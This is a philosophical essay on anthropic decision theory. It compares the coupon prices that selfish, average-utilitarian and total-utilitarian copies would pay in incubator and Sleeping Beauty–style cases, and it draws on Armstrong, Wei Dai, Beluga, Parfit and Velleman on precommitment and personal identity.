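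A utilitarian who follows either of the first two rows pays what she would have wanted to pay on Sunday. In the third row she pays too little, because she leaves out the second purchase. In the fourth she pays too much, because she counts it twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff. *Anthropics*, a forum explanation of these problems, therefore pairs thirder probabilities with a causal-like decision theory. It pairs halfer probabilities (where the reference class includes only observers in one's exact position) with theories on which an agent's choice is evidence about her copies or controls what they do.

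Armstrong describes a similar trade-off when copies vote on a policy that must pass unanimously. A thirder who takes half the responsibility for the result when there are two voters votes the same way as a halfer who takes all of it. He concludes that their beliefs about probability are only slogans if they never lead to different actions. But a selfish agent does act differently under the first two rows. She buys her own coupon and cares only about what it pays her, so linking can't make up for the difference in probability. So people who agreed on the utilitarian prices could still disagree about the selfish one.

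#### Copies that are not quite identical

Agents don't have to be perfect copies for their decisions to be linked. In the 2011 version, Armstrong describes two agents on tails who both want to maximise the total, but one dislikes trading, so buying is worse for her by the equivalent of £0.05. If they treat their decisions as linked, they expect to gain £0.10 and £0.05 respectively from buying at £0.60. Both buy, so their assumption is correct. At £0.66, the expected gains are £0.01 and −£0.04, so only the first would buy and the assumption would be false.

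In his revised version, Armstrong calls a linking *self-confirming* if agents who believe in it act as it predicts. More than one linking can be self-confirming. At £0.60, agents who think their decisions are independent expect to lose £0.10 and £0.15, so both refuse, and nothing that happens shows them that they were wrong. Armstrong notes that the agents may prefer different linkings and would then have to negotiate, but he leaves that problem aside.

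### The gnome argument

In the 2014 post *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a forum user called Beluga challenged the selfish price. Beluga first looked for someone who could have chosen a price on behalf of people who didn't exist yet. A benevolent creator could do this for utilitarians, who would all share one goal, but not for selfish people, because their goals would conflict and it couldn't share them all.

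Beluga's solution was to put a gnome in each of two cells before the coin toss. A human then appears in only one of the cells if the coin lands heads, or in each cell if it lands tails. A gnome that sees a human in its cell immediately adopts that human's goal. It should also give tails a probability of 2/3, because a human was certain to appear in its cell on tails but had only a 1/2 chance on heads. This is ordinary learning from evidence, since the gnome was there all along. If the human is selfish, the gnome will advise paying up to 2/3 for the coupon, and Beluga could see no reason why a selfish human shouldn't follow this advice.

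But the same reasoning seems to give the wrong prices for utilitarians. The gnome would advise average utilitarians to pay 2/3 and total utilitarians to pay 4/5, as in the last row of the table above. If that advice is wrong, we have reason to doubt the gnome's advice to selfish people too.

A commenter called lackofcheese answered this by asking what a gnome wants if no human appears in its cell. One kind of gnome is then indifferent to everything, while another wants what a human there would have wanted. The difference affects the expected value of the gnome's advice, because it has a 1/4 chance of being in an empty cell.

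| Human's goal | Price if a gnome in an empty cell is indifferent | Price if it wants what its human would have wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 4/5 | 2/3 |
| Average welfare | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Selfish | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A total utilitarian cares about what happens to other people even in worlds where she doesn't exist. If her gnome doesn't, the gnome has a different goal from hers and she shouldn't follow its advice. The gnomes in the last column do share the utilitarians' goals in every world, and their advice agrees with Armstrong's prices. According to lackofcheese, a selfish human is indifferent to worlds without her, so both kinds of gnome share her goal and both advise her to pay 2/3:

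¼ × 0 + ¼(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − ¾*x*

#### Armstrong's replies

Armstrong objected that adding gnomes might change the problem. If the machine also created the gnomes after the toss, one for each human, every gnome would see a human, and the advice would be to pay 1/2. Beluga replied that such gnomes would be in exactly the same position as the humans, so they couldn't tell us anything new.

He also described an incubator that always creates two people but cancels any purchase the second one makes if the coin lands heads. Average utilitarians would pay 2/3, because a loss of *x* on heads lowers the average by only *x*/2. Adding someone who can't gain or lose anything can therefore affect the price. Beluga answered that the extra person affects it because they are human and so count towards the average, whereas gnomes don't.

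Another of his arguments treated selfishness as an equal mixture of total utilitarianism and hatred. Armstrong had written about copies who hate each other so much that any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. Such a copy would pay nothing for the coupon, because on tails her own gain and her rival's cancel out and on heads she can only lose. In a mixture of the two goals, the hatred and the concern for the other copy cancel each other, which leaves concern for oneself. Averaging the two values of buying gives

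½(1 − (3/2)*x*) + ½(−½*x*) = ½ − *x*

so the price is 1/2.

The argument assumes that the hater stops hating in worlds where she doesn't exist, while the total utilitarian still cares about people in those worlds. If the hater keeps hating in those worlds, she is pleased when somebody else loses *x* on heads. That pleasure balances the chance that she loses *x* herself, so buying is worth 0 to her at any price. The mixture is then worth ½ − ¾*x*, so the price is 2/3. Like the gnome case, both versions of the argument depend on how an agent values a world that doesn't contain her.

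Armstrong agreed that this was the issue. He said that he had compared what selfish people and average utilitarians get in worlds where they exist, and that his critics had shown the two can also assign different values to worlds where they don't exist.

Beluga then made a case for 1/2 as well, speaking for an imaginary egoist who cares about the person in his cell only if that person is him. If the coin had landed the other way, somebody else might have been in the cell, but the egoist sees no reason to identify with that person just because they would have been in the same place. He can't win money from the people in the other cell or the other world, and he doesn't care whether they exist, so he decides as an average utilitarian would. Beluga wondered whether the ordinary idea of selfishness doesn't give one answer here.

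### Two ways to be selfish

Later in 2014, Armstrong agreed that ordinary selfishness determines what people should want when they have a single future that changes gradually, but not when a machine might create them, a duplicate or both. We can extend selfishness to those cases in more than one way, and he saw no point in arguing about which extension was the real one.

In his 2017 revision, Armstrong names the two main extensions. A *psychologically selfish* agent values whichever copy exists when only one does, so if the incubator creates somebody exactly like her on heads, she counts that person as herself. A *physically selfish* agent cares about one particular individual. If the incubator creates a duplicate instead of her on heads, she is indifferent to what happens to the duplicate.

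| Agent | Value of buying on heads | Value of buying on tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | −*x* | 2(1 − *x*) | 2/3 |
| Average utilitarian | −*x* | 1 − *x* | 1/2 |
| Psychologically selfish | −*x* | 1 − *x* | 1/2 |
| Physically selfish | −*x* if she exists, otherwise 0 | 1 − *x* | 2/3 |

If the coin lands heads, the physically selfish agent has a 1/2 chance of not existing, which halves its expected loss to *x*/2. So buying is worth ½(−*x*/2) + ½(1 − *x*), the same as the gnome's formula.

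The pattern isn't limited to coupons. Let *P*(*w*) be the probability of a world *w*, let *n*(*w*) be the number of copies in it, and let *T*(*w*) be their total payoff. A psychologically selfish copy who is equally likely to be any of the copies in a world expects *T*(*w*)/*n*(*w*) there, so she ranks policies by

Σ *P*(*w*) × *T*(*w*)/*n*(*w*)

which is the expected average. Now suppose there are *N* individuals whom the machine might create, and each is equally likely to be among the *n*(*w*) it does create. A physically selfish individual has an *n*(*w*)/*N* chance of existing in *w*, and expects *T*(*w*)/*n*(*w*) if she does. Multiplying the two gives *T*(*w*)/*N*. Since *N* is the same in every world, she ranks policies by their expected total.

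A selfish agent therefore acts like an average utilitarian if she assumes she will exist, and like a total utilitarian if she takes into account the chance that she won't. Political philosophers face the same choice when they imagine people choosing principles behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing who they will be. Christian Tarsney remarks in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* that selfish agents would choose average utilitarianism behind one particularly natural version of the veil. If the veil also hid whether they would exist, and they valued nonexistence at zero, they would choose total utilitarianism.

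#### What counts as a copy

An early objection to the 2011 argument shows that the averaging has to be limited to copies. Suppose an experimenter takes a hundred people off the street and tosses a coin. She tells 99 of them how it landed and tells the other one the opposite. If you hear "heads", it seems obvious that you should pay up to 99p for a ticket that pays £1 on heads, because only one person in a hundred has been misled.

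But suppose we consider only the people who hear "heads", just as the 2011 argument is limited to the people who face the decision. Each of them gains 1 − *x* if the coin landed heads and loses *x* if it landed tails, so the price is 50p. A selfish agent who used this method would hardly ever learn anything from evidence.

The method fails because all one hundred people exist however the coin lands. A selfish person cares about herself in both cases, and if the coin landed tails, she would almost certainly have heard "tails". The stranger who hears "heads" in that case isn't a copy of her, so even a psychologically selfish agent has no reason to value that stranger's money as her own. Both kinds of selfish agent pay up to 99p. The comparison with average utilitarians therefore works only if we have already decided whom a selfish agent counts as herself, and the principle of irrelevant inside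 details doesn't determine that.

#### The presumptuous philosopher

The methods that give 1/2 and 2/3 give very different probabilities if one world contains far more copies than the other. Bostrom devised the example of the presumptuous philosopher as an objection to thirder reasoning. Physicists have two equally good theories, one on which the universe contains a trillion observers and one on which it contains a trillion trillion trillion. Before they can run an experiment to decide between them, a philosopher announces that the larger universe is almost certainly the real one, because it contains so many more observers like him.

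Armstrong assumes that the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger a trillion trillion. A total utilitarian philosopher would accept bets at odds of a trillion trillion to one that he lives in the larger universe. Armstrong finds this no stranger than any other case of accepting a tiny chance of an enormous gain, because if the philosopher is right, a trillion trillion people win their bets. Armstrong says a selfish philosopher would bet at even odds, since he gains only from his own bet.

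By his own later distinction, this is true only if the philosopher is psychologically selfish. A physically selfish philosopher might be any one of a trillion trillion candidates, and only one of them exists in the smaller universe. He has almost no chance of existing in that universe, where he would lose the bet, so he accepts the same extreme odds as the total utilitarian. Anyone who finds such odds absurd for an egoist, and who trusts their intuitions about numbers this large, has a reason to prefer psychological selfishness.

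### What an original should commit its copies to

The incubator has no original, but the agent that expects to be copied is one, and it can decide on a policy before the coin toss. Suppose it will have one successor on heads and two on tails, and each will be able to buy the coupon. Let *k* be how much a gain for both tails successors matters to the original, compared with the same gain for the single heads successor. Buying is worth ½(−*x*) + ½*k*(1 − *x*), so the highest price is

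*k*/(1 + *k*)

If the original averages over its successors, *k* is 1 and the price is 1/2. If it adds them up, *k* is 2 and the price is 2/3. An original that thinks two futures are better than one, but not twice as good, might set *k* at 1.5 and commit its copies to paying up to 60p.

Precommitment can therefore produce any of these prices, because it enforces the original's valuation of its successors without determining what that valuation is. An original that always has exactly one successor never has to decide what *k* is, which is perhaps why the word "selfish" seems to specify an agent's values more fully than it does.

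A physically selfish original can disagree with its copies even before anyone learns anything. Suppose the original cares only about the successor in its old body, which survives however the coin lands. A second body will exist only on tails. The old body loses *x* on heads and gains 1 − *x* on tails, so the original wants its successors to pay no more than 1/2. But a successor who wakes up without knowing which body it is in, and who cares only about the individual it happens to be, is willing to pay 2/3, because it counts the possibility that it is in the second body and would not have existed on heads.

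At a price of 60p, the original expects to lose 10p if the successors buy, while each successor expects to gain 5p by the gnome's formula. So the original would pay up to 10p to prevent the purchase, either by precommitting or by passing on the goal "money for the one in the old body". A successor in the second body with that goal would care about a loss on heads, even though it wouldn't exist in that case. Both successors would then calculate as the original does and pay no more than 50p.

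If the original values any lone successor fully and averages over them when there are two, its psychologically selfish successors already agree with it about the coupon. The original then doesn't need to precommit or change its goals, at least as long as the successors don't know which copies they are.

### How far the resemblance goes

An average utilitarian normally averages over everybody, but the price of 1/2 requires an average over the copies alone. Suppose there are Ω other people whom the toss doesn't affect. On heads, buying lowers the average by *x*/(1 + Ω). On tails, it raises the average by 2(1 − *x*)/(2 + Ω). The gain and loss balance at a price of

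(2 + 2Ω)/(4 + 3Ω)

| Number of other people (Ω) | Highest price |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.571 |
| 10 | 0.647 |
| 100 | 0.664 |

As the population grows, the price an ordinary average utilitarian would pay approaches 2/3, because an extra copy hardly changes the population's size, so two gains count for almost twice as much as one. In a world with billions of people, she would pay almost exactly what a total utilitarian pays. A psychologically selfish agent still pays 1/2, since she doesn't care about other people.

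Armstrong's treatment of the doomsday argument contains another difference. According to this argument, humanity will probably die out early, because we would be more likely to find ourselves among a small number of humans than among a huge number. Armstrong looks for a bet that would show this pessimism. Suppose event X would ensure humanity's survival, so that 1,000 people ever live instead of 100. Event Y has nothing to do with survival. Each has a probability of 1/2, and the agent can choose between a coupon that pays her £1 if X happens and one that pays her £1 if Y happens.

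To an average utilitarian, £1 is worth 1/1,000 in the larger population and 1/100 in the smaller one. The coupon on X pays only when the population is large, so its expected value is 0.0005. The coupon on Y may pay in either case, so its expected value is 0.00275, which is 5.5 times as much. She would much rather bet on Y, even though she is no more pessimistic about survival than anyone else. A selfish agent who already exists and knows that any payout will go to her values both coupons at 50p.

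Tarsney argues that average utilitarians should often act like egoists, which might make them seem closer to selfish agents who precommit. If solipsism is true, only one mind exists, so that mind's welfare is the average. Tarsney imagines an average utilitarian named Ava who gives solipsism a probability of one in a billion and otherwise believes that there are 10¹⁸ beings with welfare. She can take 1 unit for herself or give 1,000 units to each of 1,000 others. The gift raises the expected average by about 10⁻¹². Taking the unit raises it by about 10⁻⁹, almost entirely because of the slight chance that she is alone. As an average utilitarian, she should therefore take the unit, even though the gift would almost certainly do a million times more good.

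This doesn't support the claim about copies. Ava acts selfishly because she isn't sure other people exist, and she would gladly help them if she were. A selfish copy knows there may be another copy and still doesn't care about it. Tarsney's result also depends on how Ava treats her own existence as evidence. *Saving average utilitarianism from Tarsney* responds with the self-indication assumption, which makes a world with 10¹⁸ observers 10¹⁸ times more likely relative to a world with one. The probability of solipsism then falls to about 10⁻²⁷, and the gift is again worth about a million times as much as the selfish option.

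Once a selfish copy knows that she is the chooser in the gift choice, she takes, while an average utilitarian still gives. Before the toss, they would have chosen the same policy. A total utilitarian and a physically selfish copy would have chosen it too, because both copies exist whichever one becomes the chooser. The gift choice therefore can't show whether a selfish agent is more like an average utilitarian or a total one.

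### What would settle the selfish price

To settle the dispute, both sides need to know how the agent ranks worlds in which somebody exactly like her exists and she does not. More facts about the coin or the rooms wouldn't help, because both sides already agree about them.

An original can answer this before it is copied. Suppose a machine will leave it with exactly one successor, and a coin toss will decide whether that successor wakes up in the old body or in a perfect duplicate. If the original would pay as much to give the successor 1 unit of pleasure in the duplicate as in the old body, it is psychologically selfish in the relevant sense. If it would pay nothing for the successor's pleasure in the duplicate, it is physically selfish and identifies with the old body. Determining *k* also requires knowing how much the original would pay to benefit both successors when there are two.

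This question is harder to ask of someone the incubator has just created. She had no earlier self who could choose between possible successors, and she can't help a person who would have existed if the coin had landed differently. The price she would pay for the coupon may be the only evidence of which kind of selfishness she has. If so, telling her that a selfish agent ought to pay 1/2, or 2/3, would just be telling her which kind to have.

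It would be more useful to show that one of these preferences is incoherent. In the discussion of *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, lackofcheese suggested such an argument against the lower price: some agents who pay 1/2 would raise their price to 2/3 on learning which cell they were in, even though the cell doesn't affect what the coupon pays.

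## What happens when a copy learns which one it is

A copy that wakes up without knowing which one it is can plan what to do if it finds out, but once it knows, it may no longer want to follow the plan. In the gift choice, this is because following the plan would leave the chooser worse off and benefit only the other copy. But Wei Dai, responding to the 2011 version of Armstrong's theory, found a case in which a selfish agent abandons a plan that affects only herself.

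### The Room 1 ticket

The incubator always puts someone in Room 1, and it puts a second person in Room 2 if the coin lands tails. An experimenter tells the person in Room 1 where she is and offers her a ticket that pays $1 on heads. What is the most she should pay?

Suppose she is selfish and averages over the people she might be. Before she learns her room, she considers the plan "if I am in Room 1, buy the ticket for $*x*". On heads, she is certain to be in Room 1 and gains 1 − *x*. On tails, she has a 1/2 chance of being in Room 1 and losing *x*, and a 1/2 chance of being in Room 2 and paying nothing. The plan is therefore worth

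½(1 − *x*) + ½(−*x*/2) = ½ − ¾*x*

and she would commit to buying at any price below 2/3. Then she learns that she is in Room 1. If she still considers heads and tails equally likely but now counts only the payoff in her own room, the ticket is worth

½(1 − *x*) + ½(−*x*) = ½ − *x*

and she wants it only below 1/2. At a price of 60 cents, the commitment was worth 5 cents to her beforehand, but buying the ticket now has an expected cost of 10 cents.

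Wei Dai pointed out that someone could exploit inconsistent prices like these to make her lose money for certain. For example, a bookmaker could charge her 4 cents for a binding agreement to sell her the ticket at 60 cents if she turns out to be in Room 1. She signs because she values the agreement at 5 cents. Once she knows she is in Room 1, she would pay up to 10 cents to cancel it, so he charges her 9. She has now lost 13 cents and has no ticket, however the coin landed. If there is someone in Room 2, that person has lost 4 cents. An agent who foresaw this wouldn't sign, but she would be turning down a plan she thinks is worth having.

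Armstrong replied that learning she is in Room 1 changes the agent's utility as well as her information. Her utility on tails was the average for the two rooms, and it becomes the utility of the person in Room 1 alone. She pays up to 2/3 if she keeps her commitment and up to 1/2 if she breaks it, but breaking it may leave her open to exploitation.

Armstrong's consistency principle covers only copies that share the original's preferences. He counts selfish copies as having different preferences, even if they are the same agent at different moments, so the principle doesn't require her to keep the commitment. This leaves open what she should pay.

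### Why the price changes

Being in Room 1 is also evidence about the coin. It was certain on heads and had only a 1/2 chance on tails, so a halfer who updates in the ordinary way now gives heads a probability of

½ ÷ (½ + ¼) = 2/3

The price she will pay in Room 1 depends on whether she changes this probability, the payoffs she counts, or both.

| What she changes on learning her room | Probability of heads | Her loss on tails | Highest price |
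|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | *x*/2 | 2/3 |
| Only whose payoff counts | 1/2 | *x* | 1/2 |
| Only the probability | 2/3 | *x*/2 | 4/5 |
| Both | 2/3 | *x* | 2/3 |

If she updates both whose payoff counts and how likely tails is, the price stays the same. Her loss on tails counts for twice as much as it did in the plan, but the odds of tails against heads are halved. Wei Dai's agent changes only whose payoff counts, so she reverses her planned choice. Armstrong is right that the news affects what she cares about, but it also changes the odds.

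Someone might understandably leave the probability at 1/2. Learning that one is in Room 1 is like learning that it is Monday in Sleeping Beauty, a problem about which Armstrong describes three intuitions that can't all be right: heads should have a probability of 1/2 when Beauty wakes up, it should still be 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday, and she should update in the usual way. Halfers who update give up the second intuition, and thirders give up the first. An agent who keeps both has to give up ordinary updating, and she then changes her price in Room 1.

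#### Selfish agents who keep their price

A physically selfish agent, who cares about one particular individual, pays 1/2 both before and after learning her room. On Armstrong's figures, there is a 1/4 chance that only she exists, a 1/4 chance that only the other candidate exists and a 1/2 chance that both do. Before she learns her room, the plan to buy in Room 1 is worth

¼(1 − *x*) + ¼ × 0 + ½(−*x*/2) = ¼ − ½*x*

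which is positive if *x* is below 1/2. When she learns that she is in Room 1, two cases remain. Either the coin landed heads and she is the person it produced, or it landed tails and she is in the first of the two rooms. Each had a probability of 1/4, so they are now equally likely, and the ticket is worth ½ − *x*. At 60 cents, she rejects the plan beforehand, when it is worth −5 cents, and rejects the ticket afterwards, when it is worth −10.

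There is a general reason why neither she nor the updating halfer reverses. Suppose that a plan applies only if an agent hears certain news, and that she gains or loses nothing from it if she doesn't. If she updates in the ordinary way, then

value of the plan beforehand = probability of the news × value of following the plan afterwards

The plan's value is the value of buying the ticket once the agent knows she is in Room 1, multiplied by the probability that she learns this. That probability is positive, so the two values have the same sign. For the halfer, the probability is 3/4. Once she knows, buying the ticket at 60 cents is worth about 6.7 cents to her, so the plan is worth 5 cents. For the physically selfish agent, the probability is 1/2 and the ticket is worth −10 cents, so the plan is worth −5 cents.

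#### A hundred people and one lie

The objection about the hundred people, one of whom hears the wrong result, also came from Wei Dai, and it is a more extreme version of the same problem. Before a selfish person hears anything, the plan "if I hear 'heads', buy the ticket for 60 cents" is worth

½ × 0.99 × 0.40 − ½ × 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.195

or 19.5 cents. If she then hears "heads" and averages only over the people who heard the same thing, the purchase has an expected cost of 10 cents.

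Armstrong first answered that an average utilitarian would get this right. On heads, 99 people gain 1 − *x*, and on tails one person loses *x*, so averaging over all 100 people gives a price of 99 cents. Wei Dai replied that this changes whom the agent averages over. Armstrong had reached his answer for selfish agents in the incubator by averaging only over people who might be "me", and averaging over everyone who exists would give a price of 2/3 for the Room 1 ticket instead of 1/2.

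Armstrong's next, preliminary thought was that an agent who considers only the people who heard "heads" must also account for how much more likely they were to hear it if the coin landed heads. Updating on this in the ordinary way brings the price back to 99 cents. The same correction brings the Room 1 price back to 2/3, so Armstrong's answer to the second objection also works against the first.

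Without the correction, an agent would change her betting odds only when evidence ruled out a possible world. Wei Dai noted that if the universe is infinite and everything possible happens somewhere, no observation would do that. People exactly like her would be hearing the same words somewhere after the coin had landed the other way.

#### Reversals without selfishness

Agents who all want the same thing can also change their minds when they learn their roles. In a puzzle by the forum user Psy-Kosh, an organiser tosses a coin and randomly picks one of ten people as a decider if it lands heads, or nine of them if it lands tails. The deciders, who don't know how the coin landed, all answer yes or no. "Yes" sends $100 to a charity on heads and $1,000 on tails, while "no" sends $700 either way.

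Before anyone learns their role, "yes" is worth $550 and "no" is worth $700. But someone who learns she is a decider should give tails a probability of 9/10. "Yes" then seems worth $910, so she wants to abandon the policy she and everyone else preferred.

If the deciders instead keep the money for themselves, and each gets the full amount, the reversal disappears. Before learning her role, a selfish person expects $455 from a policy of "yes" and $350 from "no". Once she learns she is a decider, she expects $910 from "yes" and $700 from "no", so she prefers "yes" both times.

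In *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, lackofcheese considers "yes" a mistake in the charity version. On this view, agents with linked decisions should consider the effects of those decisions in every world that seemed possible at the start, including those their observations have since ruled out. A decider who does this goes back to comparing $550 with $700.

### Jack and Roger

lackofcheese found a price reversal in the opposite direction, from a lower price to a higher one, for the coupon that pays $1 on tails. Armstrong gave the names Jack and Roger to the two people the incubator might create. As before, there is a 1/2 chance that both exist, a 1/4 chance that only Jack does and a 1/4 chance that only Roger does.

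Suppose an agent cares only about his own happiness, averaged over everyone he might be. Before he learns his name, he counts a loss of *x* on heads and a gain of 1 − *x* on tails, so he pays up to 1/2. If he then learns that he is Jack, he stops considering the world with only Roger in it. Buying is now worth

¼(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − ¾*x*

If the copy learns that he is Roger, he will pay up to 2/3, and he will pay the same if he learns that he is the other copy. Before he learns which one he is, he refuses to pay more than 1/2, even though he knows that he must be one of the two and that he will be willing to pay 2/3 as soon as he finds out which.

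A bookmaker could also exploit the agent by buying a coupon from him for 55 cents, telling the agent his own name, and then selling the coupon back to him for 65 cents. Each person the bookmaker deals with loses 10 cents, whichever way the coin landed.

Once he knows his name, Jack would rather buy the coupon at 55 cents, and he would have wanted to buy it if he had turned out to be Roger. By the standard he has then, refusing it makes him worse off in both cases. An updateless agent sometimes has good reason to accept a loss in one situation because it makes a larger gain possible in another, but lackofcheese pointed out that this refusal isn't such a trade, so that reasoning doesn't justify ignoring his name.

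Armstrong first thought that treating the decisions as linked would remove the paradox. After asking lackofcheese to spell out the steps, he concluded that the problem was the agent's goal, which he doubted was a valid utility function. Under a valid one, an uncertain prospect is worth the probability-weighted average of the values of the possible worlds. If Jack assigns −*x* to the world with only Jack and 0 to the world with only Roger, an equal chance of the two is worth −*x*/2. But the agent counts it as −*x* until he learns his name. He averages over the people in a world, as a halfer would, but ignores worlds without him, as a thirder would.

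The agent can correct the goal by settling on either physical selfishness, in which case he pays 2/3 throughout, or psychological selfishness, in which case he pays 1/2 throughout. Armstrong's objection shows that the agent has to choose one of these, but not which.

In response, lackofcheese said that the self-sampling assumption also excludes worlds in which the agent doesn't exist, and that it is a halfer position. Armstrong answered that if this makes the assumption incoherent, he has no problem with that. But lackofcheese had already conceded that someone who follows the assumption wouldn't change his price. Such a person has a 1/2 chance of being Jack whether the coin lands heads or tails, so learning his name leaves the probability of tails at 1/2. According to lackofcheese, the result may be somewhat trivial but is still worth knowing, because the faulty goal looks reasonable at first.

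The agents in the Room 1 and Jack and Roger cases make the same mistake. In both plans, an agent's own payoff on tails has a weight of 1/4, because the coin has a 1/2 chance of landing tails and she then has a 1/2 chance of being each of the two people. When she learns who she is, she raises that weight to 1/2 but leaves the weight on heads unchanged. This lowers the price of a ticket that pays on heads and raises the price of a coupon that pays on tails.

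### Bets and transfers

The rule that prevents reversals assumes that an agent gains or loses from the plan only if it hears the news. The Room 1 ticket meets this condition because nobody in Room 2 buys anything. It is a *bet*, meaning that the plan affects only the agent who acts on it. The gift choice is a *transfer* and fails the condition, because the plan "if I am the chooser, give" benefits a selfish agent only if it learns that it is not the chooser.

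Suppose a fair coin decides which copy chooses. Both copies exist either way, so halfers, thirders and both kinds of selfish agent agree on all the probabilities. Before a copy learns its role, a shared policy of giving is worth 1/2 unit more to it than one of taking, because giving is equally likely to lose it 1 unit or gain it 2. Once it learns that it is the chooser, giving would only lose it 1 unit. A halfer who updates correctly therefore switches from giving to taking, and so does a physically selfish agent. Neither has made a mistake about probability. They switch here even though neither reverses about the Room 1 ticket.

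More generally, suppose a copy has a probability *p* of being the one that acts, that acting costs it *c*, and that the other copy gains *b*. Before it learns its role, the plan is worth

(1 − *p*)*b* − *pc*

and afterwards the acting copy simply loses *c*. With equal chances, the copies prefer the plan beforehand and the acting copy rejects it afterwards whenever the cost is positive but smaller than *b*. If *b* is 0, they reject any positive cost both times, so there is no conflict.

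A single choice can combine a bet with a transfer. Suppose the Room 1 ticket costs 70 cents. The updating halfer rejects it both before and after she learns her room, because her highest price is 2/3. Now suppose that whenever the person in Room 1 buys a ticket, anyone in Room 2 gets 20 cents. The plan is now worth

½(0.30) + ½ × ½(−0.70 + 0.20) = 0.025

to her beforehand, so she would commit to it. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, the 20 cents can't go to her, and the ticket is worth about −3.3 cents. She reverses again, even though her probabilities are correct.

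The imaginary egoist in Beluga's *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* makes a similar distinction. He would pay in the counterfactual mugging, which he sees as a transfer between two of his possible selves. In his view, both come from the same past self, and the transfer increases their total fortune. He sees no such transfer in the coupon case.

According to *Where do selfish values come from?*, a selfish agent won't pay in the counterfactual mugging if its utility depends on its own perceptions or if its concern narrows with each observation. Wei Dai therefore considers both designs reflectively inconsistent. When either agent sees the losing side of the coin, it stops valuing the self who would have won. The chooser in the gift choice likewise stops valuing the other copy, but that copy actually exists and could still receive the 2 units.

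### What removes each reversal

Specifying the selfish goal better, and using probabilities that match it, is enough to fix the reversals in bets, but the reversal in a transfer remains as long as each copy's goal is still its own good.

| Case | Specify the selfish goal and update | Keep the earlier commitment | Rewrite the goal to count both copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 ticket | Price stays at 2/3 or 1/2 | Price stays at 2/3 | Not enough by itself |
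| Jack and Roger | Price stays at 1/2 or 2/3 | Price stays at 1/2, even though either would then pay 2/3 | Not enough by itself |
| Gift choice | Chooser still takes | Chooser gives but would rather take | Chooser gives and wants to |

Commitment works in all three cases if all that matters is that the agent follows its plan. But it also preserves any mistake in the plan. If the agent who doesn't know his name commits to paying no more than 1/2, Jack and Roger will both have to turn down coupons they want. Before committing, he should decide how much he values worlds where only the other one exists.

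Changing an agent's goal can make her bet worse. Suppose an agent in Room 1 now cares about the average payoff of all the copies, but still raises the probability of heads to 2/3 when she learns her room. The highest price she will pay rises from 2/3 to 4/5, as in the third row of the earlier table. She would have rejected a plan to buy the ticket at 75 cents, but now she buys it. For an agent who counts every copy in each world, the news that *somebody* is in Room 1 is no evidence about the coin, because somebody is there however it lands. To keep her original price, she has to keep using a probability of 1/2.

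In the gift choice, by contrast, the chooser knows everything relevant, so changing how it updates makes no difference. Defining "me" more carefully doesn't help either if each copy still ends up with a goal that refers only to itself. A goal that named one particular copy would end the disagreement, but the other copy would then want something other than its own good, so adopting that goal would already mean rewriting the agent's goals.

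The two kinds of reversal also differ in who can prevent them. Armstrong notes that on Sunday Beauty can commit both her Monday and Tuesday selves, but that her Monday self can't commit her Tuesday self, who won't remember the commitment. This limit doesn't matter for a bet, because each copy can specify its own goal or make its own commitment after it wakes up, as long as it hasn't yet learned which one it is. It does matter for a transfer, because only the original can bind both copies.

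## Who counts as oneself, and how far the new goal should reach

Only the original can give both copies a new goal, so it has to decide before the copying whose good that goal will include. In the gift choice, where the chooser can give up 1 unit so that the other copy gets 2, the original wants the chooser to give if the chooser's share of the original's concern, *w*, is below 2/3. If the other copy would get *g* units instead of 2, the threshold is *g*/(1 + *g*). So an original that cares nine times as much about the chooser as about the other copy still wants the chooser to give up 1 unit if the other copy would get 10.

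The arithmetic doesn't determine *w*. A selfish original has to work out which successors are itself, or close enough that it should care about them in the same way.

### What each theory of survival recommends

The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is a set of psychological connections. According to Velleman's *Persons in Prospect*, these include remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention and continuing to hold a belief or desire. An original has such connections to both of its copies. Moore and Gottlieb's *Never forget where you came from* summarises Parfit's conclusion that some future people aren't me, but I have just as much reason for special concern about them as if they were. A selfish original that agrees sets *w* at 1/2 and passes on equal concern for both copies.

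Parfit also thought that a copy has reason to care about the other copy. In his Branch-Line Case, a scanner on Earth records his body and a machine on Mars builds a Replica, but the scanner damages his heart, leaving him a few days to live. The Replica promises to look after Parfit's family and finish his book. Parfit claims that dying while the Replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival. He admits that this is hard to believe, because to care about the Replica's future in this way he has to trace their connection back to the scan and then forward through the Replica's life. If he is right, the chooser in the gift choice already has reason to care about the other copy's pleasure, and the rewrite only makes it easier to act on that reason.

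This concern fades, though. Parfit says that leaving behind a Replica made forty years ago would be better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as survival. Suppose the chooser at first cares about the other copy as much as itself, and this concern halves every ten years. The chooser gives as long as the other copy's pleasure counts for more than half as much as its own, which is true for the first ten years, and takes after that. When the original considers a choice in year forty, it may care less about both copies because they will have changed a lot by then. But if they have changed equally, it still cares about them equally and wants the chooser to give. So even an original that agrees with Parfit has a reason to fix the goal in advance if its copies will face choices late in life.

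Velleman disagrees with Parfit about the Branch-Line Case. He thinks what matters is being able to think of someone as "me" without first picking that person out. For example, he remembers his grandfather taking him to the Empire State Building. The memory shows the trip from the child's point of view because it is a trace of the child's experience, much as a photograph is a picture of whatever was in front of the camera. Two copies resemble each other, but neither inherits traces of the other's experiences, so they aren't on what he calls "first-personal terms".

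Each copy inherits traces of the original's experiences and plans. So by Velleman's standard, the original is connected in the right way to both copies, although they aren't connected to each other. This is the pattern of concern that causes trouble in the gift choice. The original again has reason to pass on equal concern, but here the rewrite gives the chooser a concern it would otherwise have no reason to feel.

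#### Two people all along

Noonan's *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics* attributes the "multiple occupancy" view to David Lewis and Robinson. On this view, two people existed from the start and shared a body and mind until the duplication, so one person never becomes two. When the original thinks "I want my own good", two people are thinking it. Because they share every thought, neither can want something for herself that the other doesn't also want for herself.

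Suppose they know that whoever keeps the old body will be the chooser. Neither knows whether she is the chooser, so each expects 1 unit if the chooser gives and 1/2 if the chooser takes. The rewrite is like a contract between two people who don't yet know which of the two they are. Both have reason to accept it, although one will lose by it.

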